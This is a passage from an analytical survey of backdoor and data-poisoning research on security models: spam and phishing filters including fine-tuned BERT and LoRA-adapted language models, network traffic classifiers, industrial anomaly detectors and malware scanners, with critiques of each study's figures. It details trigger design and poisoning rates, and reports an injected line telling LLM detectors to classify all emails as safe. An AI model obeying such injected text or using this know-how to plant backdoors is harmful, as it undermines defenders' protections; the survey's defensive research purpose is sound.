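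They report results for only one poisoning rate, which does not establish 73 as the minimum. They also did not test whether part of a quotation would be enough. The filter might have learned "Pascal" alone, as Lelle's models learned "RFC" or "per" from a longer phrase.

The attacker in this experiment is an outside supplier who trains the filter for a company, as in *BadNets*. Roychoudhury and Veldanda concede that this scenario may not apply to Google or Microsoft, which train their own filters. They have in mind smaller businesses that buy a filter or collect their training mail from third parties. A supplier can give spam any label, but someone who can only send email to the company has to get the same 73 false labels past its labelling process, which the experiment did not test.

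Poisoned examples with correct labels would remove the obstacle. *A Textual Clean-Label Backdoor Attack Strategy against Spam Detection* tests this on text messages and reports that specially written, correctly labeled examples could teach a model the trigger words "with a correct setting". Text messages are short, so a trigger competes with less other evidence than it would in a long email.

### Filters built on downloaded language models

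A company can also inherit a backdoor even if it trains its filter only on its own untampered mail. Companies build many text classifiers by fine-tuning a general language model that someone else has published. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) tested whether a backdoor in the published model would survive fine-tuning, with spam detection as one of their three tasks.

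The triggers were five meaningless fragments, such as "cf" and "mb". Their rarity also helps the backdoor survive fine-tuning, which mostly changes what a model has learned about words that occur in the fine-tuning data. A company's mail will hardly ever contain "cf". If the trigger were a common word, the company's own examples would overwrite the meaning the attacker had planted.

Even so, fine-tuning can damage a backdoor, because it also changes the parts of the model that all words share. Kurita and colleagues countered this by penalizing poisoning steps that pulled the model in the opposite direction from the fine-tuning they expected. In one version, they first replaced the model's internal representation of each fragment with the average for ten words typical of the class they wanted. The penalty helped most when the attacker lacked the victim's data. On film reviews, an attacker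 who had only a different collection of reviews succeeded 14.5 percent of the time with the plain *BadNets* method and 99.8 percent with the penalty. Clean accuracy was 92.7 percent with the penalty, compared with 92.9 percent for an untampered model.

In the spam experiment, the victim fine-tuned BERT on Enron emails, and the attacker wanted messages classified as "not spam". Kurita and colleagues put 30 fragments into each test message, with messages averaging 328 words. Those messages were often chains of several emails, so a single email would have contained fewer fragments, but a phishing email containing "cf" and "mb" would still look broken to its target. Using a quotation in the signature as the trigger would avoid this problem. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) tested a related method on Enron and on LingSpam, a small collection built around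 a mailing list for linguists.

Researchers now build phishing detectors on larger language models in much the same way. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) fine-tunes several such models with LoRA adapters, the small add-ons that Lelle poisoned. There appears to be no published test of a planted trigger in such a detector. The nearest substitute is Lelle's prompt classifier, which used the same kind of adapter and also chose between two labels. Lelle added the poisoned examples to the clean ones without replacing any, so the model trained on the same amount of correctly labelled material at every poisoning rate. Lelle's result makes it likely that a phishing detector could learn a trigger too. It gives little indication of how many poisoned emails this would take, since Lelle used only 546 training prompts and the phishing collections are far larger, with one containing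 over 18,600 examples.

In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) warn of a similar problem in models that analyse security alerts. A model they fine-tuned on a limited data set seemed to have improved but had acquired a significant bias.

Other detectors use a commercial language model to classify emails without fine-tuning it. The company then has no training set to poison, although the provider's training data remain a possible route. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025) attacked three such models, all now superseded, through the email text. They inserted a line telling the model to classify all emails as safe, which worked on 12.3 percent of phishing emails with Grok-3, 4.2 percent with GPT-4o and 1.3 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. This is evasion rather than a backdoor, because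 nobody had tampered with the models' training.

### Would an explanation tool reveal the trigger?

Acosta-Ruiz and colleagues (2025) poisoned five classical classifiers, which are simpler than neural networks. They combined a trigger word in the middle of the message with character-level poisoning, which alters individual letters. This makes the backdoor harder to measure, because altered letters can hide suspicious words from a filter whether or not it has learned a trigger. Isolating the trigger's effect would require runs without the altered letters.

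Their audit is more interesting to a defender. They used LIME, a tool that estimates which words were responsible for a classifier's decision. LIME makes many copies of a message, leaves out different words in each, and records how the classifier's output changes. If the output changes sharply whenever "Thornbury" is missing, LIME gives the word a large weight. In the audit, the trigger was influential in 97 percent of cases.

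The 97 percent score is a good result for a test of whether LIME ranks a known trigger among the influential words, but it is less useful to an operator who suspects nothing. No ordinary email contains the trigger before the attacker uses it, so an operator could run LIME on every message in the archive without seeing it. The operator might come across it in the poisoned training examples, but LIME would list "deposition" among thousands of innocent words that also push messages towards ham.

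LIME becomes useful once somebody reports a phishing email that got through. An investigator who runs it on that message doesn't need to know the trigger in advance, because a proper name that outweighs "verify" and "password" stands out. Searching the training data for that name would then lead to the poisoned examples. The audit is therefore much stronger evidence that LIME can help investigate an incident than that a company could find a backdoor before anyone uses it.

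### A poisoning study without a backdoor

Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, tested what they call adversarial and data poisoning attacks on filters built from BERT and GPT-2, an early text generator. Neither attack planted a backdoor, but some of the filters missed every spam message.

The first attack added "magic words" to spam. To find them, Tang and Li trained a separate, simpler classifier and made small changes to its numerical representation of spam messages until it classified them as ham. They kept the words whose values had changed most and that occurred only in ham. For the Enron mail, this gave eleven words, including "kaminski" and "enrononline". The filters had learned these words from the company's real correspondence. The untampered filter already let the altered messages through, so the attack does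 not meet the middle condition of the definition.

The "data poisoning" consisted of training a filter on one collection of messages and testing it on another, without adding or altering any training examples. GPT-2 missed 0.9 percent of Enron spam when trained on Enron mail and 32 percent when trained on LingSpam. BERT, trained on Enron mail and tested on text messages, caught all the spam but also flagged 80 percent of the legitimate messages. These large failures came from testing the filters on kinds of messages they had not been trained on.

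Tang and Li also varied the position of the added words, and their results offer a useful clue about triggers. Every filter missed all the spam when the words came at the start of a message. The filters missed between 27 and 53 percent when the words came after the first sentence of an Enron message, and at most 5.4 percent when they came at the end, which is close to the rate without any attack. Tang and Li attribute this to the way language models use early context to interpret what follows.

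A simpler explanation is that the filters read only the first 32 tokens of each message. One passage that Tang and Li put in front of the spam is a sentence made from the eleven words. It has 27 words and seven punctuation marks, which makes 34 tokens, and more once the software splits unusual names into pieces. The filter therefore probably processed none of the spam that followed. Words at the end of a long message had no effect because they came after the first 32 tokens.

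*Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks Against NLP-Based Phishing Detectors* (2026) also found that the start of a message matters more than the end, but the effect was far smaller. Text at the start of phishing emails lowered the detection rate from 99.7 to 95.9 percent, and text at the end lowered it to 99.0 percent.

A cut-off on input length affects a backdoor during both training and use. The LSTM in the quotation experiment read up to 2,000 words, enough to include the end of nearly any email. A filter that reads only the first 32 tokens would miss a closing quotation in most training messages as well as in the later spam. The poisoned examples would then just be mislabeled spam, which might make the filter slightly worse but could not teach it to respond to the quotation.

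### What happens to a trigger in real mail

Most filters clean the text before passing it to the model. Roychoudhury and Veldanda removed links, numbers and punctuation, converted everything to lower case, dropped very common words such as "the", and reduced the remaining words to their stems. The Pascal quotation became something like "letter longer usual lack time make short blaise pascal", which still triggered the backdoor. Lelle's trigger, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", would have shrunk to "rfc section". A trigger consisting of a web address or an invoice number would have disappeared.

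A trigger can still work after text cleaning changes it, as long as the change is the same in training and in use and the result is still rare. Spelling correction could defeat a nonsense trigger by turning it into a common word. If the software changes "cf" to "of", almost every email contains the trigger, and the poisoned examples no longer have a distinctive feature for the filter to learn. "Thornbury" might also be changed, unless the dictionary includes names. A phrase of correctly spelled words would stay intact, but Lelle found that everyday words make a weaker trigger.

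There is some evidence that preprocessing undoes small alterations to emails. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) used an automated attack to change words in phishing emails until five detectors misclassified them, then passed the altered emails through two levels of preprocessing. One detector then correctly classified 350 of the 374 emails it had misclassified, but another corrected only 46 of 104. However, the altered words were meant to fool an untampered model, and preprocessing only had to bring them closer to normal text, whereas a planted trigger can already be normal text.

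Most commercial email uses HTML formatting, which adds another step, the conversion to text. Tang and Li list tricks that spammers use on filters, such as splitting a word with formatting code or encoding its letters, so that the filter reads something different from what a person sees. A backdoor attacker, by contrast, needs the filter to extract the trigger in the same form every time. If the company changes the software that converts HTML to text, a trigger that depended on the old conversion may stop working.

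The quotation experiment may have avoided much of this difficulty by accident. Roychoudhury and Veldanda discarded null samples, which made up 852 of the original 1,897 spam messages (45 percent) but only 3 percent of the ham. They don't explain the difference. One plausible cause is that their program could not extract text from HTML-only messages, which are more common in spam. If so, the experiment left out the kind of spam in which a text trigger is least certain to reach the model.

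A trigger in an email's text may leave its headers, sender reputation and links unchanged, so a filter that also checks these can still block the email. Suppose a mail system adds scores for the sender and the links to its text model's score. The phishing email from the Naive Bayes example had a text score of +12, which the five invented names lowered to −7.6. If a newly registered sender domain adds 3 and a suspicious link adds 6, the total is +1.4, and the system blocks the email even though the backdoor worked as planned. Some systems also block any message with a known malicious link, whatever its other scores.

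If a single model instead learns from the text, the sender and the links together, a strong enough trigger could outweigh the other evidence, because all of it feeds into one verdict. But if the poisoned examples were harmless newsletters from a reputable address, a neural network or a decision tree may learn that the phrase indicates legitimate mail only when the sender and links are similar. The same phrase in a phishing email from an unknown server could then have little effect. Nelson and colleagues let their attacker control only the body of a message, which is a realistic limit for many senders. Neither the quotation experiment nor the fragment experiment tested a trigger against evidence from outside the text.

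### The distance to a commercial filter

Commercial systems usually have several such sources of evidence. The security company Kaspersky has demonstrated a backdoor in its DeepQuarantine model, which its research site Securelist describes as only one component of the company's anti-spam system. Even if an attack has a 100 percent success rate against one component, the share of phishing that reaches an inbox could be much lower.

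The experiments are also small. The LSTM was trained on about 3,553 emails, and its results for spam come from about 157 test messages. LingSpam has 2,827 emails, of which 468 are spam. The Enron collection is larger, at about 33,000, but its legitimate mail comes from a company that collapsed in 2001. Even the "modern" phishing collection in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* dates from around 2020. Tang and Li's tests across collections show how badly a filter can do on mail that differs from its training data, so the clean accuracy of 97 to 98 percent in the quotation experiment might not carry over to a company's inbox. The trigger could carry over better than the rest of the filter, since a rare phrase looks the same in any collection.

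The quotation experiment also didn't test whether the backdoor lasts over time. Roychoudhury and Veldanda trained each filter once and tested it on mail from the same collection, whereas a working filter retrains on new mail, including phishing that users have reported. In the Naive Bayes example, ten spam messages containing an invented name cut the name's value from 3.9 units to about 1.5. If users reported ten phishing emails that contained all five names, and the filter retrained on them as spam, the next phishing email would score about +4.4, and the filter would block it.

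## Backdoors in network traffic classifiers and anomaly detectors

A traffic classifier trains on flows labelled benign or malicious, as an email filter trains on ham and spam. An anomaly detector trains only on activity its operator believes was normal, so an attacker has to poison it differently.

An attacker who can change a classifier's training labels could add the trigger to recorded attacks and label them benign. An attacker who only controls a computer on the network can send harmless traffic that contains the trigger, which the victim will have good reason to label benign.

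An anomaly detector has no labels to falsify. Cheng and Yuan (2024), in *Backdoor Attack against One-Class Sequential Anomaly Detection Models*, reject adding an attack with the trigger to the training data because simple rule-based checks could filter it out. Walita, Erba and colleagues (2023), in *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, note that an attacker often can't predict what readings a future attack will produce. Both teams therefore used only normal data to make the trigger familiar to the detector, expecting that a later attack accompanied by the trigger would look familiar enough to pass.

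Research papers do not always distinguish classifiers from anomaly detectors. In *PCAP-Backdoor*, Chathoth and Lee (2025) describe their target as a model for network anomaly detection, and they took its input features from Kitsune, a well-known anomaly detector. But they trained the model on labelled attacks as well as benign traffic, so it was a classifier. A detector trained only on normal activity may not share its weaknesses.

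### From packets to flow records

An attacker controls packets, but the model usually receives only a summary of them. A trigger that works in real traffic must therefore change the summary in a way the model can recognize, without breaking the connection.

Bachl and colleagues (2019), in *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, used the packets' time-to-live value as a trigger, mainly to test ways of removing backdoors. Each router reduces this value by one so that a lost packet cannot circulate forever. Packets in the same flow usually take the same route and arrive with the same value. If nine packets of a flow arrive with a value of 54 and one arrives with 55, the average changes from 54 to 54.1. A flow record that includes only this average hardly reveals the trigger, because averages differ from flow to flow anyway. If the record includes the standard deviation, the trigger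 changes it from 0 to 0.3, which stands out because it is 0 in most ordinary flows. If the record leaves out time-to-live values, the trigger never reaches the model.

In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023) needed a trigger that would survive a coarser summary of the traffic. They used logs from Zeek, a popular monitoring tool that writes one line per connection. Their software grouped all connections that involved the same internal computer and the same destination port within 30 seconds, then calculated counts, sums, minimums and maximums for each group.

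Suppose a computer opens 40 connections to a web port within 30 seconds, with 4 to 50 packets each and 600 packets in total. An attacker who controls the computer opens five more connections of 80 packets each. The number of connections rises to 45, the total to 1,000 packets and the maximum to 80, while the minimum stays at 4. The record omits the order of the connections and the contents of the packets, so neither can serve as a trigger. The maximum is a more reliable sign than the total, because it will be 80 whenever the other connections in the group are smaller, while the total depends on whatever else the computer was doing.

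The attacker can add connections, but removing real ones would disrupt the activity that the trigger is supposed to accompany, so the trigger can raise counts and totals but not lower them. The added connections must also fall within the same 30-second window. Otherwise the model receives two records, each with only part of the trigger.

### Triggers in botnet traffic

For their main experiment, Severi and colleagues used part of CTU-13, a public collection of traffic recorded on a university network. This part contains about nine million connections, some from computers that had been infected with Neris, a program that adds them to a botnet (a network of hijacked machines). The attacker had a small sample of similar traffic and could not change labels or interfere with training.

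The researchers identified the eight features that best separated botnet traffic from benign traffic. For each feature, they chose a value near the top of its range in botnet traffic, then searched the attacker's sample for a real botnet record close to those values. They used the connections behind that record as the trigger, adding them to benign groups in the training data and keeping the "benign" label.

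This choice of trigger avoids a weakness of clean-label poisoning. A benign group that contains botnet-like connections looks malicious, so the model has to learn something new to label it correctly, whereas a harmless newsletter already looks like ham. Gradient boosting, one of the two models in the experiment, would concentrate on these groups because it builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it.

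With 0.1 percent of the training examples poisoned, the attack succeeded up to 70 percent of the time against gradient boosting. With 1 percent, the success rate reached 95 percent. The neural network was more resistant, with the full trigger working about 70 percent of the time and a shortened version about 40 percent. In their conference slides, Severi and colleagues call the success rates at 0.1 to 0.5 percent poisoning "notable" for both models. Results varied between runs, partly because triggers with more connections tended to work better.

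Clean accuracy would be a poor measure of side effects here, because benign traffic vastly outnumbers botnet traffic. The untampered gradient-boosting model was 99.9 percent accurate even though it missed 7.5 percent of the botnet records. Severi and colleagues instead compared F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught. Poisoning changed the F1 score by less than 0.037 on average.

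They measured success on 200 botnet records that an untampered model had caught before the trigger was added. The untampered model probably would not have let many of them pass with the trigger, at least in the version that copied real botnet connections, since those connections look malicious themselves. The experiment also assumed that the poisoned groups would keep their benign label. A company that labels traffic with the help of other security tools might find the copied connections suspicious and label the groups malicious, which would teach the model the opposite of what the attacker wanted.

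The attack's success also depended heavily on how the software summarized the traffic. In another test, an autoencoder (a network that compresses records) turned blocks of 100 connections into features for the neural network. The trigger took up 50 connections, half of each poisoned block, yet the attack succeeded only 6.6 percent of the time with 1 percent of the training data poisoned. With 10 percent poisoned, it succeeded 63.4 percent of the time. Severi and colleagues had expected a weaker attack because the autoencoder learns to rebuild traffic in general, not to separate the two labels. A low poisoning rate therefore worked only when the summary preserved the trigger well.

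### Bursts of packets from one device

Chathoth and Lee put their trigger directly into recordings of raw packets. They assumed the attacker knew which features the victim used but could not tamper with the software that calculated them. One data set came from a small industrial system in which a controller runs an electric motor that simulates a pump. The other contained more than seven million packets from household and office devices, some of them under attack.

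The trigger was a short burst of extra packets with a fixed length and spacing. Kitsune's 115 features include running averages and spreads of packet sizes and timing, so a burst shifts several of them. The researchers gave the extra packets plausible headers and sequence numbers, and Wireshark, a standard program for inspecting traffic, showed no warnings about them. In most tests, the poisoned traffic was benign and came from a single device. The victim supplied all the attack traffic in the training data.

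At a poisoning rate of 2 percent, between 78 and 98 percent of the triggered traffic passed as benign for seven of the eight attack types. Only 39 percent passed for the eighth, traffic from Mirai, a botnet that infects internet-connected devices. Chathoth and Lee suspect that the Mirai recordings were too small and spread over too many devices for one device to contribute much. Shorter gaps between the trigger packets made the attack more effective. Longer bursts generally did too, as expected, because the trigger acts through averages.

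Chathoth and Lee claim success with 1 percent poisoned data or less, but the evidence for that is weaker because their table of results is for 2 percent and several of their charts combine rates from 0.5 to 10 percent. They also compare their backdoor with an attack that relabels malicious traffic as benign until the model misses all of it, which required false labels on 15 to 80 percent of the data. This comparison favors the backdoor, because the other attack uses no trigger and has to stop the model from recognizing a whole type of attack.

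Chathoth and Lee do not report how an untampered model handles the same triggered traffic, which would have been a more useful comparison. The bursts resemble benign packets, so adding them to an attack could pull its averages towards benign values and get some of it past an untampered model. That part of the success would be due to evasion rather than the backdoor. Severi and colleagues' trigger is less open to this doubt because it was made of connections that normally count as evidence against the sender.

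### How an autoencoder detects an anomaly

Many of the detectors that compress and rebuild records use a neural network called an autoencoder. It has too little room to store every value separately, so it relies on regularities in the normal data and rebuilds records less accurately when they break those regularities. The detector raises an alarm if the reconstruction error, usually the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt values, exceeds a threshold.

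Suppose a detector monitors the speed of a pump and the flow in the pipe behind it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. In normal operation the two values are nearly equal. The autoencoder can store only one number, so it stores their average and uses it to rebuild both values. For a speed of 0.62 and a flow of 0.58, it stores 0.60 and rebuilds both values as 0.60. Each is off by 0.02, so the error is 0.0004, which is below the threshold of 0.01 and raises no alarm.

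An intruder then interferes with the plant, and the detector receives a speed of 0.2 and a flow of 0.8. The average is 0.5, both rebuilt values are off by 0.3, and the error is 0.09, nine times the threshold. The combination of readings triggers the alarm, since each would be ordinary on its own.

### Impossible pump settings as a trigger

Walita and colleagues planted a trigger in a detector of this kind for a water-supply network. Their data came from BATADAL, a detection contest based on a real, medium-sized network with seven storage tanks and eleven pumps. Each row contained 43 readings from one point in time. The training file had 48,107 rows of normal operation, and two test files each contained seven attacks, such as tampering that makes a tank overflow.

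Twelve of the readings recorded the states of actuators (pumps and valves) as 0 or 1. Of the 4,096 possible combinations of these states, 4,008 never occurred in the training data. The attacker used one of the missing combinations as the trigger and wrote it into 2, 5, 10 or 20 percent of the training rows, leaving the normal sensor values unchanged. During an attack on the plant, the attacker would replace the actuator states reported to the detector with the same combination.

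The researchers tried random combinations and also searched for effective ones with methods developed for evasion. The triggers found by searching worked best. The table shows recall, the share of attack rows that set off an alarm, for the best version of the attack.

| Test | Untampered detector | Backdoored detector |
|---|---|---|
| Fourteen attacks, trigger added for the backdoored detector only | 0.58 | 0.19 |
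| Separate set of attack rows, trigger added for the backdoored detector only | 0.999 | 0.522 |
| Ordinary test data, no trigger | 0.597 | 0.465 |

The recall of 0.19 in the first row is an average of the best results observed for each attack. It corresponds to an attack success rate of 81 percent, but the untampered detector already missed 42 percent of the attack rows. The second row is an average over runs with different random starting points, and the attack looks less effective there. The drop of 0.477 in the paper's abstract is the difference between the two figures in the second row, although its placement next to the recall of 0.19 may suggest that the two belong together.

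The effect also varied widely between attacks. For one attack, recall fell from 1.0 to 0.07. The detector missed two others entirely, although it had caught only about a third of their rows before the tampering. For two more, recall fell only from 0.89 to 0.84 and 0.83. When the attacker could change only the actuators connected to one controller, average recall over the fourteen attacks fell only from 0.58 to 0.52.

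The detector never trained on abnormal sensor values with the trigger, so it is not obvious why the attack works. A likely reason is that the error is an average over all readings. If the autoencoder rebuilds a pump state of 1 as 0.4, the squared difference is 0.36, which adds about 0.008 to the average over 43 readings. In one of the experiments, most thresholds were below 0.005, so a single badly rebuilt pump could set off an alarm. A detector trained on the trigger can rebuild all twelve actuator states well, which leaves only the errors in the sensor readings, and these may be too small to reach the threshold. The detector would still catch attacks that disturb the sensors strongly, which would explain why concealment was so uneven. Walita and colleagues did not test this explanation.

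They also did not test the untampered detector on rows with the trigger. An unfamiliar combination of pump states should raise its error, but overwriting twelve readings also removes any evidence of the attack in them. The search for good triggers may even have found combinations that mislead an untampered detector. Some of the fall in recall could therefore be evasion, and the published figures do not show how much.

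The last row of the table shows another problem for the attacker, which is that the backdoored detector also missed more ordinary attacks, with recall down by 13 percentage points. Accuracy fell by less than 2 points because most of the test rows were normal. An operator might miss the damage by checking only accuracy, but would have a good chance of noticing it by replaying known attacks.

The attack requires a lot of access. Someone, such as an employee or the outside firm that builds the detector, has to add rows to the training data. The attacker must later be able to disturb the plant and change the actuator states on their way to the detector. But the attacker needs no model of how the plant will react and no heavy computation during the attack.

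### Normal log entries as a trigger

Cheng and Yuan attacked detectors that process sequences of events, such as the log entries of a supercomputer. These detectors, called one-class because they train only on normal sequences, classify a sequence by its distance from the centre of the normal ones. The experiments used 40-entry sequences from two public log collections, BGL and Thunderbird.

The trigger consisted of the normal entries around an attack. Cheng and Yuan picked 50 normal sequences, chose six positions to vary, and made 200 copies of each sequence with different normal entries in those positions. This gave 10,000 altered sequences, none containing anything abnormal, in a training set of 100,000. A detector can learn from so many near-copies that the six positions hardly matter as long as the other 34 entries are in place. An attacker can later put up to six abnormal entries in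 those positions.

The attacker in this study was a computing service that trained the detector for a customer. Besides using altered sequences, it added two training goals. One moved the altered sequences towards the centre of the normal ones, and the other kept each altered sequence close to its original. Someone who can only add log entries to a company's records cannot change the training goals, so the study does not show that data poisoning alone would be enough.

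Clean detectors already missed many of these sequences. On the Thunderbird logs, one of them missed 99.94 percent of sequences with a single abnormal entry and 14.2 percent of those with six. A backdoor therefore gives an attacker almost no advantage when a sequence has one abnormal entry. It helps only when there are several, and Cheng and Yuan report that backdoored detectors still missed a large share of those sequences. In three of the four combinations of detector and log collection, the backdoored detector caught about as many ordinary attacks as the clean one. In the fourth, recall fell from 82.8 to 70.6 percent.

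The trigger is also harder to use than a phrase in an email, because the attacker has to reproduce most of one of the 50 chosen sequences around the abnormal entries. On a busy machine, other programs could add their own entries and break the pattern.

### Poisoning a detector little by little

An attacker can also work without a trigger, by slowly changing what the detector treats as normal. Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) studied this in *Antidote*, using a detector for large networks that learns the main patterns in which traffic volumes rise and fall together. It treats variation that fits these patterns as normal and raises an alarm if they leave too much of the traffic unexplained. An attacker who plans to flood a particular route can send extra traffic along it beforehand, so that heavy variation on that route becomes part of the learned patterns. The extra traffic is less conspicuous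 if the attacker spreads it over many weeks, adding a little more before each retraining. The poisoned detector missed far more floods than the unpoisoned one.

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested gradual poisoning on autoencoders that monitor industrial plants. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the detector and its retraining schedule but could change only sensor readings. The plant's controller received the same false values as the detector. Readings that raised an alarm did not enter the training data. The poisoning succeeded only if the detector then accepted the planned attack and raised no alarms on clean data.

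The researchers used two methods to choose the poisoned readings. One moved in steps from normal values towards the attack, halving the remaining distance when it could and taking smaller steps when the detector raised an alarm. The other traced the training process backwards to calculate which readings would have the greatest effect. Both methods worked on artificial wave signals, but only for moderate changes. In one series of tests, the largest change they could hide required more poisoned samples than clean ones.

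They then tested both methods on SWaT, a data set recorded at a small water-treatment plant built for research in Singapore. Ten of its attacks used false sensor readings that the detector could model properly. Neither method could conceal any of these attacks at full size. Most involved values far outside the normal range. In one, the reported water level reached 1.814 on a scale where the highest value in normal operation was 1.0.

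Kravchik and Shabtai then scaled the attacks down. Four of the ten now evaded the detector, but one of these needed no poisoning because its error was already below the threshold. Adding two related sensors to the detector blocked the other three, even at smaller sizes. Lowering the threshold blocked the fourth.

### Why the results differ

Physics ties together the readings in an industrial plant. A tank cannot keep filling without an inflow, so a false water level has to agree with flow meters and pump states. Traffic on a network route is much less constrained, because anyone with access can send more of it at any time, and traffic on other routes doesn't have to change as a result. Rubinstein's attacker could therefore create real variation in traffic, while Kravchik and Shabtai's had to invent readings that contradicted the rest of the plant.

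The two conflict in the pump and pipe example because the small autoencoder can store only one number, so it can rebuild only points on a single line. To hide an attack reading with a speed of 0.2 and a flow of 0.8, poisoning would have to turn that line until it passed through that point. If the line also passes through the middle of the normal range, at 0.5 and 0.5, the detector will rebuild a normal reading of 0.9 and 0.9 as 0.5 and 0.5. This gives an error of 0.16, so the detector raises a false alarm whenever the pump runs fast. Kravchik and Shabtai suggest that the small number of adjustable values in their models had a similar effect, since changing them to accept an attack also changed the results for normal data.

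A trigger can avoid some of this conflict. No normal row contains an impossible combination of pump states, so a detector can learn to reconstruct one without losing much of what it needs for normal rows. The bright pixel in the corner of the *BadNets* digits worked for the same reason. In Walita and colleagues' experiment, ordinary recall fell, which shows that the separation between the trigger and ordinary data was far from perfect.

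The attackers also had very different powers. Walita and colleagues let the attacker add any rows to the training data, with no check for alarms, and later overwrite twelve readings that only the detector would see. Kravchik and Shabtai considered it unrealistic for an attacker to control the plant's internal network, and did not allow it. The two studies also judged the attacks' success differently. Walita and colleagues considered it a good result if the detector caught half of the attack rows, but Kravchik and Shabtai counted a single alarm as failure.

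In some tests, a later attack also overcame the resistance they found. Kravchik and Shabtai published this poisoning attack with Battista Biggio in 2021, and Walita and colleagues reran it with the original code on seven of the SWaT attacks. None of the seven poisoned detectors raised an alarm during the attack it had been poisoned to accept. However, the attack samples were artificial versions of the recorded ones, and Walita and colleagues could not get comparable results on the BATADAL data.

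They also tested each poisoned detector on the six attacks it had not been prepared for. The detectors missed the attack in 26 of the 42 cases. Those poisoned to accept a very high water level missed every other attack in the set, including some that reported too low a level. None of these attacks carried a trigger, so the poisoning had made the detectors more tolerant in general rather than planting a backdoor.

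## Backdoors in malware scanners

A backdoor in an email filter gets a phishing email delivered, but a ransomware attachment still has to pass a malware scanner. The phrase that triggers the filter's backdoor does not affect the scanner, which examines the file. The attacker would need a second backdoor in the scanner, with a trigger inside the attachment.

Independent antivirus engines usually label the files used to train malware scanners, so an attacker usually cannot choose the labels. For this reason, the most careful clean-label work on security models concerns these scanners. Severi and colleagues designed their malware attack to work without control of the labels. The attacker adds a trigger, which is a pattern of feature values, to harmless training files and later to malware.

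The main tests used EMBER, a public collection that describes 1.1 million Windows programs by 2,351 features each. The training set had 600,000 labelled files, half of them malicious. One scanner was built with LightGBM, a widely used gradient-boosting program, and the other was a neural network. Before the poisoning, the LightGBM scanner missed 1.7 percent of the malware and the neural network missed 1.1 percent.

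### How importance scores guide the choice of trigger

Correctly labelled files tend to teach a scanner a trigger only weakly, so Severi and colleagues looked for features that strongly influence the scanner. They used SHAP, a tool that divides a model's score for a file into contributions from each feature. For example, if a scanner gives a file a log-odds score of +3, where positive numbers mean malware, SHAP might attribute +4 to the file's text strings, −1.2 to its size and +0.2 to its timestamp. Summing the absolute values of a feature's contributions over all training files measures how much the scanner relies on that feature.

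Severi and colleagues then gave each chosen feature a value that occurs in real harmless files, and they compared three ways of picking it. The rare-value trigger takes the least common value of each influential feature. The weak-value trigger takes values that are fairly common but have little effect on the scanner's verdict in either direction. Both methods pick each value separately, so once three or four values are chosen, the combination usually matches no existing file.

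The attacker builds the blended trigger one feature at a time. The first step is to choose a feature and value that strongly suggest harmless software. The attacker then repeats the search using only the training files that have that value. Even when the trigger has 32 features, hundreds or thousands of real files can match it, so a poisoned file that contains it looks unremarkable.

### What realism and concealment cost

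One attack on the LightGBM scanner used a weak-value trigger of only 8 features and 6,000 poisoned files, 1 percent of the training set. The scanner then recognised 2.8 percent of the triggered malware that it had caught before. With 1,500 poisoned files, it recognised 31 percent. Its accuracy on ordinary files hardly changed.

In that experiment, the attacker could change any of the 2,351 numbers, called features, that describe a file, without producing a file that matched them. Most features are very hard to control in practice because the software computes 2,316 of them by hashing, which sorts items such as text strings into a fixed number of groups and counts the items in each. Severi and colleagues also dropped features that depend on several others, such as the total number of sections in a program, which rises whenever someone adds a writable section. This left 17 features they could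 set in arbitrary Windows files, including the file size, the timestamp and several version numbers.

The table shows attack success rates against LightGBM with 1 percent of the training set poisoned.

| Trigger | 8 features chosen from all 2,351 | Only the 17 changeable features |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-value | 85.1% | 40.7% |
| Weak-value | 97.2% | 44.2% |
| Blended | 76.3% | 16.8% |

Severi and colleagues describe the attack with 17 features as slightly less effective, but their table shows larger losses than that suggests. The figures vary between their experiments. An attacker who could only query the scanner reached 55 percent with a weak-value trigger, although Severi and colleagues call this attacker slightly weaker than one with full access to the model.

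The blended trigger was the best hidden but the least effective, and the scanner still caught 83 percent of the malware that carried it. A rare combination of values is easy to learn, as "Thornbury" was, but it also makes the poisoned files stand out. A blended pattern already occurs in harmless files that the scanner classifies correctly, so training on a few thousand more changes the scanner little.

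Concealing the trigger did not weaken the attack when the attacker had enough influential features to choose from. A blended trigger of 16 freely chosen features succeeded 99 percent of the time with only 1,500 poisoned files, slightly more often than the other two triggers. The attack was much weaker when it used the 17 changeable features, because the scanner relied on them less.

Some of the blended trigger's success may also come from evasion, because its values are typical of harmless software. Severi and colleagues counted only malware that the untampered scanner had recognised, but they do not make clear whether the scanner had to recognise it after the trigger was added.

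The neural network was harder to backdoor and needed larger triggers. With a weak-value trigger of 16 freely chosen features, the attack's success rate fell from 79 to 46 percent even as the number of poisoned files rose from 3,000 to 12,000. Severi and colleagues do not explain why more poisoning made the attack weaker.

### Does the malware still work?

Severi and colleagues wrote a program that puts a trigger into real Windows files and tried it on 100 harmless and 100 malicious ones. It could not mark some files, mostly because they were already larger than the file size the trigger required. They then ran the marked files in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what a program does. All the marked harmless files still looked harmless. Of the malware, 61 percent still behaved maliciously with the trigger for LightGBM and 66 percent with the trigger for the neural network. Seven of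 the 100 malicious files had shown no malicious behaviour even before the change, so the trigger did not cause every failure.

Of the 100 malicious files, 47 carried the LightGBM trigger and still worked. At the weak-value trigger's success rate of 44 percent, about 21 of those 47 would get past the scanner. If the blended trigger broke as many files, it would get about 8 past. These numbers matter less to an attacker who needs only one working file and can write it to fit the trigger.

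The sandbox also recognised the malicious behaviour of those 47 files. The backdoor affects a model that reads a file without running it, so a company that also runs suspicious attachments in a sandbox has a second chance to catch them.

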